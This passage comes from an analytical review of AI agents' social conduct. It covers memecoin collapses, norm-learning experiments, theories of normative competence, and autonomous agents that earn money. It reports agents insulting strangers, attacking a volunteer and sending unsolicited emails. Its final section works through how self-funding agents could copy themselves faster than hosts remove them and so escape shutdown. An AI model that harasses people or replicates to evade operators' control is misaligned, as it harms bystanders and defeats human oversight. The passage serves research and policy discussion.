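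Walters was blunter about the token: "The token is dead. Completely." He told holders to expect no more support or buybacks, said the foundation was winding down, and promised never to let a token near Eliza again. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* reported that Walters said he owned none of the token and put its remaining value at about $305,000. That is 99.99% below its peak of $2.5 billion.

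Walters plans to keep working on the open-source software, which developers could use for free whether the token was worth billions or almost nothing.

### What moves the price

| Token | Peak market capitalisation | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| ai16z, later ElizaOS | About $2.5 billion, January 2025 | About $305,000, August 2026 |
| GOAT | Over $1 billion, late 2024 | About $80 million, October 2025 |
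| DRB | Over $40 million, March 2025 | About $18 million, later that month |

Memecoins usually fall, whether or not they have anything to do with AI, so these falls don't show that traders had realized the agents were foolish. Truth Terminal had the same character at GOAT's peak as a year later, and Grok did nothing to make DRB lose half its value.

Marino and colleagues compare this kind of trading to economist John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", in which people try to guess what others will choose rather than choosing what they think is best. A July 2026 change to pump.fun's rules illustrates this. Under a scheme called BOOST, the site began to use about 20% of the money in each newly graduated pool to buy the token during its first five minutes, and then destroy what it bought. On one Friday soon afterwards, 6.7% of tokens graduated, about eight times June's average, according to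 The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026).

The purchases start only after a token has graduated, so they can't have directly caused any token to graduate. Traders were apparently buying earlier because they knew another buyer was coming, and the tokens were presumably no better than the ones that had failed in June.

Buyers valued ai16z at nearly $100 million when its agent had only a plan to trade, so they can't have been judging its results. The change that week was that a famous investor had mentioned ai16z. A token's price could in principle measure an agent's skill if holders got a share of what the agent earned, and a working version of ai16z's fund might have worked that way.

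Prices are also a poor measure of whether people approve of what an agent does. LOBSTAR went up after Lobstar Wilde insulted a stranger and gave away its holdings by mistake. (Marino and Juels write that the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, but the token that rose was LOBSTAR. A 32% rise in SOL, a major cryptocurrency, would have added billions of dollars to its value.) Some buyers may have liked the insult, but others may have bought because they expected the story to spread.

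People who disapprove also have little influence on the price of a typical memecoin. Holders can sell, but people who own none can only keep not buying. GOAT was a partial exception because Binance offered futures on it, which let traders bet that its price would fall. But traders would make that bet because they expected the price to fall, and they might still like Truth Terminal's posts.

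## Controlled experiments: can agents learn the norms of a group?

When Lobstar Wilde wrote that it would laugh if a stranger's uncle died, at least four things could have contributed to the insult: the underlying model, the flippant persona, Nik Pash's encouragement, and an audience that kept returning. Nobody ran a copy of the agent with one of these removed, so how much each mattered is unknown. Most of the famous cases have the same problem, because the operator chose the persona, the audience rewarded whatever it found funny, and the agent's next post responded to both.

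An experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest the same. The experimenter also defines the norm, so there is no dispute about whether the agent broke it, and has a full record of what the agent saw beforehand. But these experiments are artificial. The two most relevant ones have agents run errands in a cartoon café and put emojis in exam answers, which is very different from posting on X.

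### A café with a secret rule

*NormGym* uses simple top-down maps of ten public places, including a café, a bank and a library. Six to ten agents share each map. A language model controls one of them, a newcomer, and scripts control the rest. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and on each turn it can move one square or wait.

Everyone is subject to one of 50 norms, which the newcomer doesn't know. For example, everybody must leave by the left door, agents may move only on even-numbered turns, or the queue must go two squares to the right before it runs straight back from the counter. Agents can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red cross that everyone can see for one turn. The newcomer also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing an errand, so breaking the norm is never worth it. One of the scripted agents ignores the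 norm, so the newcomer can see another agent get crosses.

The norms are deliberately silly so that a model can't have learned them in training. Its training data includes many descriptions of libraries, from which it could learn not to shout in one, but nothing about which way the queue bends in this particular café.

The newcomer has 200 turns in the café to learn the norm. On each turn it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. It then relies on its last guess in six tests, three in the café with new starting positions and three on a different map. The main measure is "joint success", which requires the newcomer to complete both errands without breaking the norm. The researchers designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A program that simply takes the shortest route therefore scores zero.

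Completed errands have to count too, because an agent can avoid every sanction by standing still. The researchers saw something similar in programs that had no language model and were trained by trial and error. When penalized for breaches and collisions, these programs waited for about 55% of their turns in the café tests and completed few errands.

### Most failures disappeared when the model knew the rule

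| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success on other maps | Errands completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The four smaller open models did much worse, with joint success of at most 4%.

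GPT-5.6 Sol failed 84 of its 150 café tests when it had to discover the norm and 14 when the researchers told it the norm (last row of the table). The model and the tests were the same, so about five sixths of its failures came from not having worked out the norm, rather than from being unable to find its way around or follow a rule while running errands. The improvement was greatest for queues, where joint success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

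It also completed more errands once it knew the norm, probably because wrong guesses had been getting in its way. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door is off limits may refuse to walk through it.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol took the tests with the norm in its instructions, so the proportion could be different for Opus 5 and Gemini. But both completed at least 90% of their errands, so finding their way around can't have been their main difficulty.

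The ranking of the three models is less certain. Each model had one learning period per norm, and all its tests for that norm depended on the same final guess, so the 150 café tests are closer to 50 independent results. Luck could explain part of the 11-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the 47-point gain from knowing the norm. Newer models might do much better.

People had a joint success rate of 88%, far above the models, but this figure counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four people would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The average participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5. The figure does show that people could solve the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to confirm.

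### Who got the red cross

The models' guesses improved most after they had received a red cross themselves, less after another agent got one, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes. Outside the café, an agent that learns only from its own penalties has to offend people before it can learn their norms.

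The experiment's design probably exaggerates the difference. The newcomer's memory covers its last ten turns, plus up to five earlier turns on which it was penalised. Judging by the published prompts, other agents' crosses appear only in the picture for the turn on which they occur, so the newcomer has no later record of them unless it mentions them in its own notes.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between turns 40 and 96, it saw other agents break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty. That is about 30 times every ten turns, which was well within its memory. It gave up the belief only when it got a cross itself.

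The models also tended to infer more rules than the norm contained. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm, and another 29% repeated its instructions. In one case it described the bent queue correctly but invented an exit route and some forbidden areas.

A model might also succeed by copying the other agents without working out the norm. To test this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit. In some tests they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every step. No agent got a cross for doing otherwise. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and, according to the researchers, never mistook the habit for the norm.

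The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Pausing breaks no rule, so a newcomer that followed the real norm but also copied the pauses would still have succeeded. The model's written guesses are better evidence that it could tell a habit from a norm, though in one of the two failures it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way. Because the eight norms were chosen from those with perfect scores, some of the scores would probably have dropped on a second attempt anyway.

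### Sanction by silence

The sanction in *Reading the Room* is less clear than a red cross over someone's head and closer to what people do online, which is to ignore the offender. Two agents running GPT-5-nano discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and a newcomer running the much smaller Gemma-3 4B tries to join in. The GPT-5-nano agents follow one of 48 silly norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing "drendal" instead of "and". They share their reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

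The newcomer has a reason to fit in, because it gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning. It mostly watches at first and takes part more as the 50 questions go on. The researchers measured how often its messages followed the norm and how many questions it answered correctly.

The newcomer largely failed to pick up the norms when it had only a memory of its last ten discussions, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a model as strong as Claude Sonnet made little difference. Norm-following rose substantially when the researchers added a "normative module", a second model that studies the earlier discussions and edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They conclude that language models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms.

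The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The basic newcomer's instructions don't mention that a norm exists. They say to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others are unwilling to engage. A newcomer that gets "No response." might reasonably try being friendlier, but that won't produce a lightning bolt. The modules, however, are instructed to look for a pattern or a rule. A fairer comparison would add a sentence to the basic newcomer's instructions saying that the group has an unwritten rule. Newcomers in *NormGym* do get such an instruction, and the best of them succeeded about half the time.

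The most successful module did the least explicit reasoning. It received transcripts of earlier discussions and instructions to edit the draft to match them, and the edited messages followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. A module that first described the norm in words and then applied it was much less consistent, ranging from 6% with one model to 63% with another. If agents failed to follow norms because they didn't reason about them explicitly, the second module should have done better than the first.

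Some modules may also have worked out the norm but failed to follow it. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but language models often count badly, and modules succeeded only 17% of the time on norms that required an exact count of some word.

More worryingly, the modules copied individual members' irrelevant habits along with the group's norm. The researchers had given members these habits, such as always using a star symbol. A careful newcomer could have ruled them out as norms, because a member without the habit was still welcome in the discussion. The modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most. In one run the norm was the lightning bolt, but the module treated a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message.

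The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave group members habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, so that copying used up words needed for the answer. Earlier research had found that young children copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by copying. The modules apparently kept copying and ran out of room for the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in these roles, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

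The module that was told only to match the transcripts was following its instruction when it copied the sonnets. The more informative result is that the modules that looked at which messages the group had ignored also copied them, though somewhat less.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether models merely imitate, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than any known to have been used in the copying tests, and the main score in *NormGym* doesn't penalise harmless copying. The two papers also share authors, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, so they aren't fully independent evidence that agents struggle with unfamiliar norms.

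### Predicting what people find appropriate

An experiment in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest otherwise. It used 555 scenarios, made by combining 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations, such as singing on a bus, crying at a job interview or belching in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

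The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. All 555 participants were further from the average than the model. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still did better than 553 participants. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

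This doesn't mean the models understand norms better than nearly everyone, because they had to predict the average, whereas people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the people rate chewing gum in class 2 and half rate it 6, and everybody knows this. Each person is then two points from the average of 4, and a model that answers 4 beats them all, although nobody was mistaken about the norm. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that people who rate appropriateness are partly reporting what others think. That seems true, but in a fair contest people would have to predict the average too.

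Three of the four models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema as less appropriate than people did, although mumbling is the polite way to talk there. Models from different companies tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Thousands of agents could therefore make the same mistake, even if their operators had chosen different models.

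### Known norms that nobody mentions

These results are compatible because they concern different abilities. A model can learn the norms of churches and job interviews from the many texts people have written about them. No text described the rules of the *NormGym* café, so a model could learn them only by watching what happened to agents that broke them.

A model that can predict what people approve of may also still fail to predict how they will react. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most of the commercial models rated appropriateness much as people did, with Claude the exception. But the models described onlookers who only condemned a breach and never felt implicated in it. Anyone who used such models to simulate a community would underestimate how much its members do to put things right.

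An agent can also know a norm and fail to apply it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro control a character in 550 simulated everyday scenes. Each scene had a simple goal, such as crossing a road, and an ordinary norm that the instructions left out, such as using the pedestrian crossing. The models achieved the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. In the washing-up scenes, they achieved the goal nearly two thirds of the time but never washed the used dish.

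Hints that named a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and hints that stated the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a list of five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A plain description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of any norm, raised it to 67.1%. So the model seems to have known the norms well enough and mainly failed to notice that one applied.

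The description was partly a hint, since its writers knew which details mattered. The models also had to interpret pictures, which may be harder for them than reading an email thread. Some of the norms require more than the user asked for, so a model that leaves a dish unwashed when it has no instruction to wash it may be thoughtless, or it may be sticking to its task, which operators often want.

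### From the café to the public cases

Most of the norms that famous agents broke were familiar. Any current model would presumably give a low rating to mocking someone who says a relative is ill, or to publishing a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected code. The low scores in *NormGym* therefore don't explain the conduct of Lobstar Wilde or MJ Rathbun, because neither agent had to discover a hidden rule.

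The thank-you email to Rob Pike looks more like Zhao and colleagues' results. Claude Opus 4.5 pursued its goal, apparently without considering whether Pike wanted the email, and the agents improved once the organisers stated the norm. This explanation doesn't fit Lobstar Wilde, whose insult was a joke about the norm it broke.

Learning unfamiliar norms matters more when the norms concern AI agents themselves. An agent can't learn much from human writing about how many agents may email one philosopher in a week, because until recently the question didn't arise. The agents on iLands would have had to learn this from people's reactions, which were mostly silence. Silence is even less informative than the "No response." in *Reading the Room*.

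Clearer feedback may not reach the agent either. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* and found that challenged authors came back in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. In the controlled part of the study, GPT-5.4 responded with something like a correction or clarification 40.9% of the time when it could read the criticism (the match with the Reddit figure is a coincidence), 7.8% when the criticism was hidden, and 7.3% when the researchers replaced it with a harmless comment of the same length.

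The experiments also depend on the assumption that breaking a norm hurts the agent, which loses points in the café and access to other people's reasoning in the debates. But for Lobstar Wilde, every insult from the public brought in trading fees, so an agent that closely tracked the consequences of its posts could have concluded that it should be ruder.

None of these experiments gave the model a rude persona or an audience that paid for bad behaviour, so they can't show how much either contributed to the public cases. The week-long comparison of OpenClaw agents on Moltbook did vary the persona file, but it measured style rather than conduct. A more useful test would give the same model a neutral or insulting persona, and an ordinary audience or one that pays for insults, then have strangers ask it for help. If the model was kind to strangers by default and became cruel only with the insulting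 persona or the paying audience, most of the blame for a case like Lobstar Wilde's would belong to the people who set it up and paid for it.

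## Theory: why a capable agent may lack judgement

If researchers ran the missing test on Lobstar Wilde's model and found that it was kind by default but turned cruel for a paying audience, people would still disagree about why. Perhaps the model couldn't recognise disapproval, or perhaps no system trained to maximise a score can follow a norm at all. It might have lacked a sense of its own limits, or it might have done what its operator and audience wanted. Each explanation has defenders and leads to different expectations about how agents will behave on social platforms.

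### Rules that nobody can finish writing

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers can't give an agent good judgement by loading it with values during training. As in the economics of contracts, nobody who delegates work can foresee every situation, so the instructions always have gaps. People fill the gaps with norms and laws, but these have gaps too, because a general rule doesn't settle every case it might cover. Groups therefore need some way to decide disputed cases, which Hadfield calls a classification institution. It can be a court, a council of elders or a conversation around a campfire. Many of its decisions come only after a dispute arises, so no training data could contain them all.

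The essay argues that an agent instead needs normative competence. It must notice when people sanction someone, work out which behaviour drew the sanction, and change its own conduct accordingly. Hadfield explains in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, that a person placed in any community in history could work out its norms by watching. A model with a fixed rule against drawing only white men may apply it to German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would ask who wanted the picture, since a history professor and the creator of the musical *Hamilton* might want different things.

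The underlying theory, by Hadfield and Barry Weingast, gives unusual weight to punishment, which includes mockery, criticism and refusing to deal with someone. It assumes that people are self-interested, so it has to explain why they would punish someone who hasn't harmed them personally. If members of a group reliably punish the same conduct, people will avoid it. To do that, the members need a single shared classification of what deserves punishment.

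X doesn't seem to have one, judging by the mixed response to Lobstar Wilde. The essay separates competence from normative compliance, which is the commitment to follow a community's rules, and argues that agents should have both. Competence alone could just make an agent a more skilful troll.

The essay also calls for institutions that agents can consult before they act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for dealings between agents. An agent that saw a breach would report it, and once someone had verified the report, other agents would restrict their dealings with the offender until it made amends. The proposal is modelled on a band of hunters in which even the lowest-ranking members could sanction Cephu, an accomplished hunter. It also ties each agent to a legal person who can answer for it. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other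 agents would change an agent's later conduct.

If Hadfield is right, agents should do worst where norms are new, local or unwritten, and improve when someone states the rule. AI Village's agents fit this prediction fairly well, because they began asking for consent after the organisers told them not to send unsolicited email. Lobstar Wilde's insult doesn't fit, because the norm against it is old and almost universal.

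### Why a line in a persona file isn't enough

An agent that has worked out a norm still needs some way to represent it. OpenClaw agents keep many of their values as sentences in SOUL.md, an approach that *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls "values-as-text". The paper argues that plain text has no structure for reasoning about values. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction to support free speech, but an instruction like that doesn't explain why speech matters or when something else matters more, so the model has to work that out.

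Training a model on people's preferences has a different weakness, because a record that someone chose A over B doesn't show whether they acted from conviction, habit, addiction or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue. Moltbook's karma scores have a similar weakness, since an upvote counts the same whether the voter found the post useful or was following an order.

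They propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind values and how those values connect. Such a model might represent honesty as important because it makes trust possible. Like a grammar, it would limit what can count as a value without determining which values anyone should hold. An agent that had the reason behind a value could apply that value to cases nobody had foreseen. MJ Rathbun was instructed not to let people "bully or intimidate" it. If that instruction had included the purpose of protecting people from mistreatment, the agent might have seen that a polite refusal of code didn't threaten that purpose.

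The agent might also have worked this out from the bare sentence, since language models are often good at inferring why a rule exists. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so there is little evidence that they would do better. Someone would also have to decide which desires are real values and which are passing cravings. Edelman and colleagues criticise theories of preference for taking such judgements from outside, but their own approach needs them too. They reply that every method does, and that it is better to make them openly. That seems fair, though it won't settle an argument with someone who thinks trolling is free expression.

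They argue more convincingly that an agent can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still harm others. iLands designed its agents to seek income, and many of them did, taking up the time of people like Jeff Sebo. If the agents had understood the company's values better, Sebo would have benefited only if the company gave some weight to his time.

### Can an optimised system follow a norm at all?

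Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, thinks that such improvements miss the problem. The target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a numerical score, and training then adjusts the first model to score higher. The argument has four premises:

- A system that follows norms must treat some boundaries as closed to any trade-off, however large the gain.
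- It must also be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross one, and it must stop because of the boundary rather than because stopping would score better.
- Training with human feedback compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score.
- The trained system always produces an output that its training favoured, so it never stops in the required sense.

Sarma concludes that these systems can only imitate following norms. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives refusal more points, but other goals can still outweigh it. Sarma thinks this is why people can still talk models out of their refusals. On this view, ChatGPT was working normally when it invented court cases for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), and the lawyers were wrong to rely on it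 as they would on a witness.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take a very different view of the same technology. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person needs, among other things, the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them and act from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that acting from a principle requires reliability rather than a feeling. A system does so if it keeps to the principle across a wide range of circumstances, including those where it would gain by breaking it.

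Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that, by that standard, frontier models already show "considerable normative competence". The models can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, reason about them more consistently than typical human subjects when the wording changes, and follow long documents that describe a character rather than list forbidden acts. But the two don't think today's systems are persons, and they doubt that future ones will be unless developers deliberately build them that way.

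Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree with Sarma about whether it matters how a system keeps to a norm. For example, software might check an agent's planned actions and block the bad ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that such a check could be part of what makes the whole system act from a principle. Sarma treats it as outside management, and as proof that the model can't govern itself. Observing the agent refuse bribes, even for years, might not settle the disagreement.

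Sarma's fourth premise is the weakest. Training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, but the finished model uses whatever dispositions training left behind and doesn't normally calculate a score before each word. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced some people who refuse bribes. Sarma replies that any disposition produced this way is "by definition" a weighted part of the reward, but that assumes the point in dispute. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity to follow norms but can never show that the capacity is present, which means no amount of good behaviour could count against the theory.

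Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set a standard that is harder to meet than their evidence suggests. An agent that is courteous only until its operator edits SOUL.md doesn't have a robust commitment to courtesy. Much of their evidence, however, concerns how well models reason when someone presents them with a case. They also cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning was rated at or above human level when the relevant features of a case were clear, and below it when they weren't. An agent on X usually has to find those features for itself.

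*Reading the Room* concludes that models don't yet have normative competence, but it uses the term differently from Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. It follows Hadfield's sense, learning an unfamiliar group's norms from its sanctions, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mean reasoning and acting in light of moral norms in general. A model could do the latter well and still be poor at learning an unfamiliar group's norms, so the two papers need not contradict each other.

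Sarma's theory implies that any of these agents would break any norm for a large enough reward, and that better models would only make this harder to detect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view allows that training could make a model keep to its norms under increasing pressure. Agents on Moltbook were generally polite, which is consistent with both views, since few of them had much to gain from being rude.

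### Knowing when one doesn't know

A dispute about boundaries does little to explain Lobstar Wilde's other mistake, giving away 52 million tokens. The agent didn't notice that something was wrong, rather than being tempted to give them away.

Samuel Johnson, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, has a theory that fits this better. In the university's *How to make wise AI systems*, he compares AI to a brilliant toddler whom nobody would trust with nuclear codes, which is close to Andy Ayrey's remark about Truth Terminal. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a way of handling problems that calculation can't solve, for example because nobody can list the possible outcomes or put the competing values on one scale. People handle such problems using rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect. Wisdom in doing so is largely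 metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. One example is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history.

In their account, metacognition is for finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. When Lobstar Wilde made its accidental gift, it failed to find missing information and to check the result. MJ Rathbun could have asked Scott Shambaugh about the refusal before accusing him of insecurity.

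Johnson and colleagues also suggest a bias toward inaction, meaning that an agent doesn't act if the action might be harmful by any one of several conflicting norms. Claude Opus 4.5's email to Rob Pike was gracious by one norm and intrusive by another, so this bias would probably have stopped it. But almost any public post breaks somebody's norms, so an agent that applied the rule strictly would hardly ever post. Johnson and colleagues want metacognition to keep the bias in check, but the agent then still has the original problem of judging which objections deserve weight.

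Knowing one's limits is also different from caring about other people. Overconfidence doesn't explain, for example, why Lobstar Wilde said it would laugh if a man's uncle died. A good con artist is acutely aware of what he doesn't know and sees things from the victim's point of view, but he doesn't care about the victim. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. But that is a correlation in humans, and a model trained to monitor its own reasoning needn't acquire the same concern.

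If the theory is right, many of an agent's worst mistakes should come when it lacks information and doesn't realise it, and a habit of checking should prevent a good share of them. Much of the evidence that models are bad at noticing when they lack information dates from 2024, several model generations ago.

Johnson and colleagues published the final version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 and plan to work with companies on computational models of human wisdom. Other researchers also wrote about metacognition that year. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) builds partly on earlier work by Johnson and the psychologist Igor Grossmann, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) surveys the field. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) is about models trained to predict how accurate their own answers will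 be. This ability is easier to score than wisdom because factual answers can be checked against an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether a stranger would welcome an email. Johnson and colleagues argue that a test of wisdom must assess the reasoning as well as the outcome, in situations detailed enough to resemble real ones.

### Perhaps only the operator's restraint was missing

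A simpler explanation, which needs none of this theory, is that the agents played the characters people gave them, audiences paid for outrageous behaviour, and operators let it continue.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives this view some experimental support. In its simulated society, an agent called Anchor was asked in its profile to create conflict. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions but carried on. Across all the sanctioned agents, the median time from a sanction to the next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as further conflict, and so as a success. The study suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on the consequences it faces.

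The result comes almost entirely from one agent. The others received only three sanctions in total, far too few to show how an agent with a peaceful profile responds to punishment. But Anchor's case closely resembles Lobstar Wilde's, because neither agent had an obvious reason to regard disapproval as punishment.

An agent may also become rude without being given a rude persona if its goal rewards rudeness. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent told to maximise retweets on X, which might learn that the most efficient method is to be "a toxic troll". Such an agent would have read its audience accurately, and the fault would lie with whoever chose retweets as the goal.

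If the deflationary view is right, changing an agent's persona or reward should change its conduct, and an agent with a dull persona and nothing to sell should post unremarkable content. This is consistent with the rarity of slurs on Moltbook and with the experiment in which persona files changed agents' posting style more than the choice of model did.

The thank-you email to Rob Pike is harder to explain this way, since AI Village's agents had no rude persona and earned nothing from annoying him. Adam Binksmith more or less accepted that the organisers should have banned unsolicited email sooner. That doesn't show that the agent's judgement was sound, because an operator can prevent almost any mistake by forbidding it in advance. An employee who needs a separate rule against every blunder has poor judgement, even if the manager could have written those rules.

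Playing a character doesn't remove the need for judgement either. An actor playing a bully insults the other actors, not the ushers. MJ Rathbun's persona included an instruction to stand its ground, and the agent applied it to a volunteer who had never agreed to be part of the performance. But operators have good reason to want agents that follow instructions, since an agent that dropped its persona whenever it disapproved would be hard to rely on. The deflationary account leaves open how readily an agent should overrule its operator, which is a question for developers as well as operators.

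### When the agent can pay its own bills

Restraint works only while the operator can exercise it. Qu and colleagues describe four levels at which that control weakens:

1. The agent uses tools, but a sponsor pays for everything and can end it by closing the program.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs and controls its own money, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off.
3. The agent rents other servers and copies itself onto them, so shutting down one copy isn't enough.
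4. The agent also revises its own methods when platforms change their defences.

Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal as a partial example of a self-sovereign agent, but it couldn't post or spend without Ayrey, so it was hardly past the first level. Lobstar Wilde came closer because it had its own money and an income from trading fees, though Nik Pash could presumably still have turned it off.

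At the third level, survival becomes a race. A family of copies persists if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the first term is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which hosts shut them down. Suppose each copy clears $6 a day after expenses and a new one costs $50 to set up. Each copy can then start another every 8.3 days, or 0.12 a day. If a copy lasts ten days on average before a host removes it, the takedown rate is 0.1 a day, and the family grows by about 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If each copy clears only $4 a day, the spawn rate is 0.08 and the family dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in income could decide whether anyone can get rid of such an agent.

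Most iLands agents seem to have been far from this. Qu and colleagues treat weak performance at freelance work as a major obstacle, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real paid projects. That figure dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Finding customers may now be harder than doing the work, as it seems to be for the agents pitching stories to Jason Koebler.

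Money also makes an agent's mistakes harder to undo. Nobody could make Treasure David return the tokens. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that moves money automatically, can be worse than a mistaken payment because in most cases even its creator can't alter or delete it. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme would keep taking people's money even after the operator shut down the agent.

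They also discuss some limits to this danger. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, and exchanges can identify customers who convert crypto into ordinary money. An agent also has to buy computing power from somebody, although Qu and colleagues list services that already accept crypto. Critics might object that these harms are not new, and they have a point, since human fraudsters already exploit irreversible payments. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a larger scale and may adopt harmful intermediate goals. Another difference is that the police can arrest a human fraudster but not an agent.

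For now, courts look for a responsible person or company. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida judge who in 2025 let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. This is harder when an agent has copied and modified itself many times since anyone controlled it. One option is to give such agents a limited legal status, a little like a company's, so that courts could fine them, seize their funds or make them carry insurance. Operators might use that status to escape blame, so Qu and colleagues would also hold liable anyone who enables an agent or profits from it. The planned non-profit for Truth Terminal, for example, shouldn't protect Ayrey from responsibility for posts he approves.

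Sanctions aimed at the agent itself may have little effect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three reasons: developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money, very capable agents may be impossible to disable, and the threat of punishment may not deter an agent whose motives differ from a human's. The third reason matters less for some penalties. Freezing an agent's funds can stop it from paying for servers even if it is indifferent to being punished, but a fine meant as a warning works only if the agent cares about the loss.

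*Superintelligence and Law* also considers agents that would treat the law as a reason for action in itself, and so obey it even when nobody could punish them. Sarma's argument implies that current training methods can't produce such an agent, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's implies that they might. Their argument also implies that researchers could test for this by checking whether an agent obeys the law when it would gain by breaking it.

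Without such a commitment, competition for money could make these agents worse even if none of them set out to cause harm. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into spam or fraud because they pay better. Copying would add to the problem, since the agents that earned the most could pay for the most copies of themselves. At the hypothetical price of $50 a copy, the $300,000 in Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have paid for 6,000 copies.
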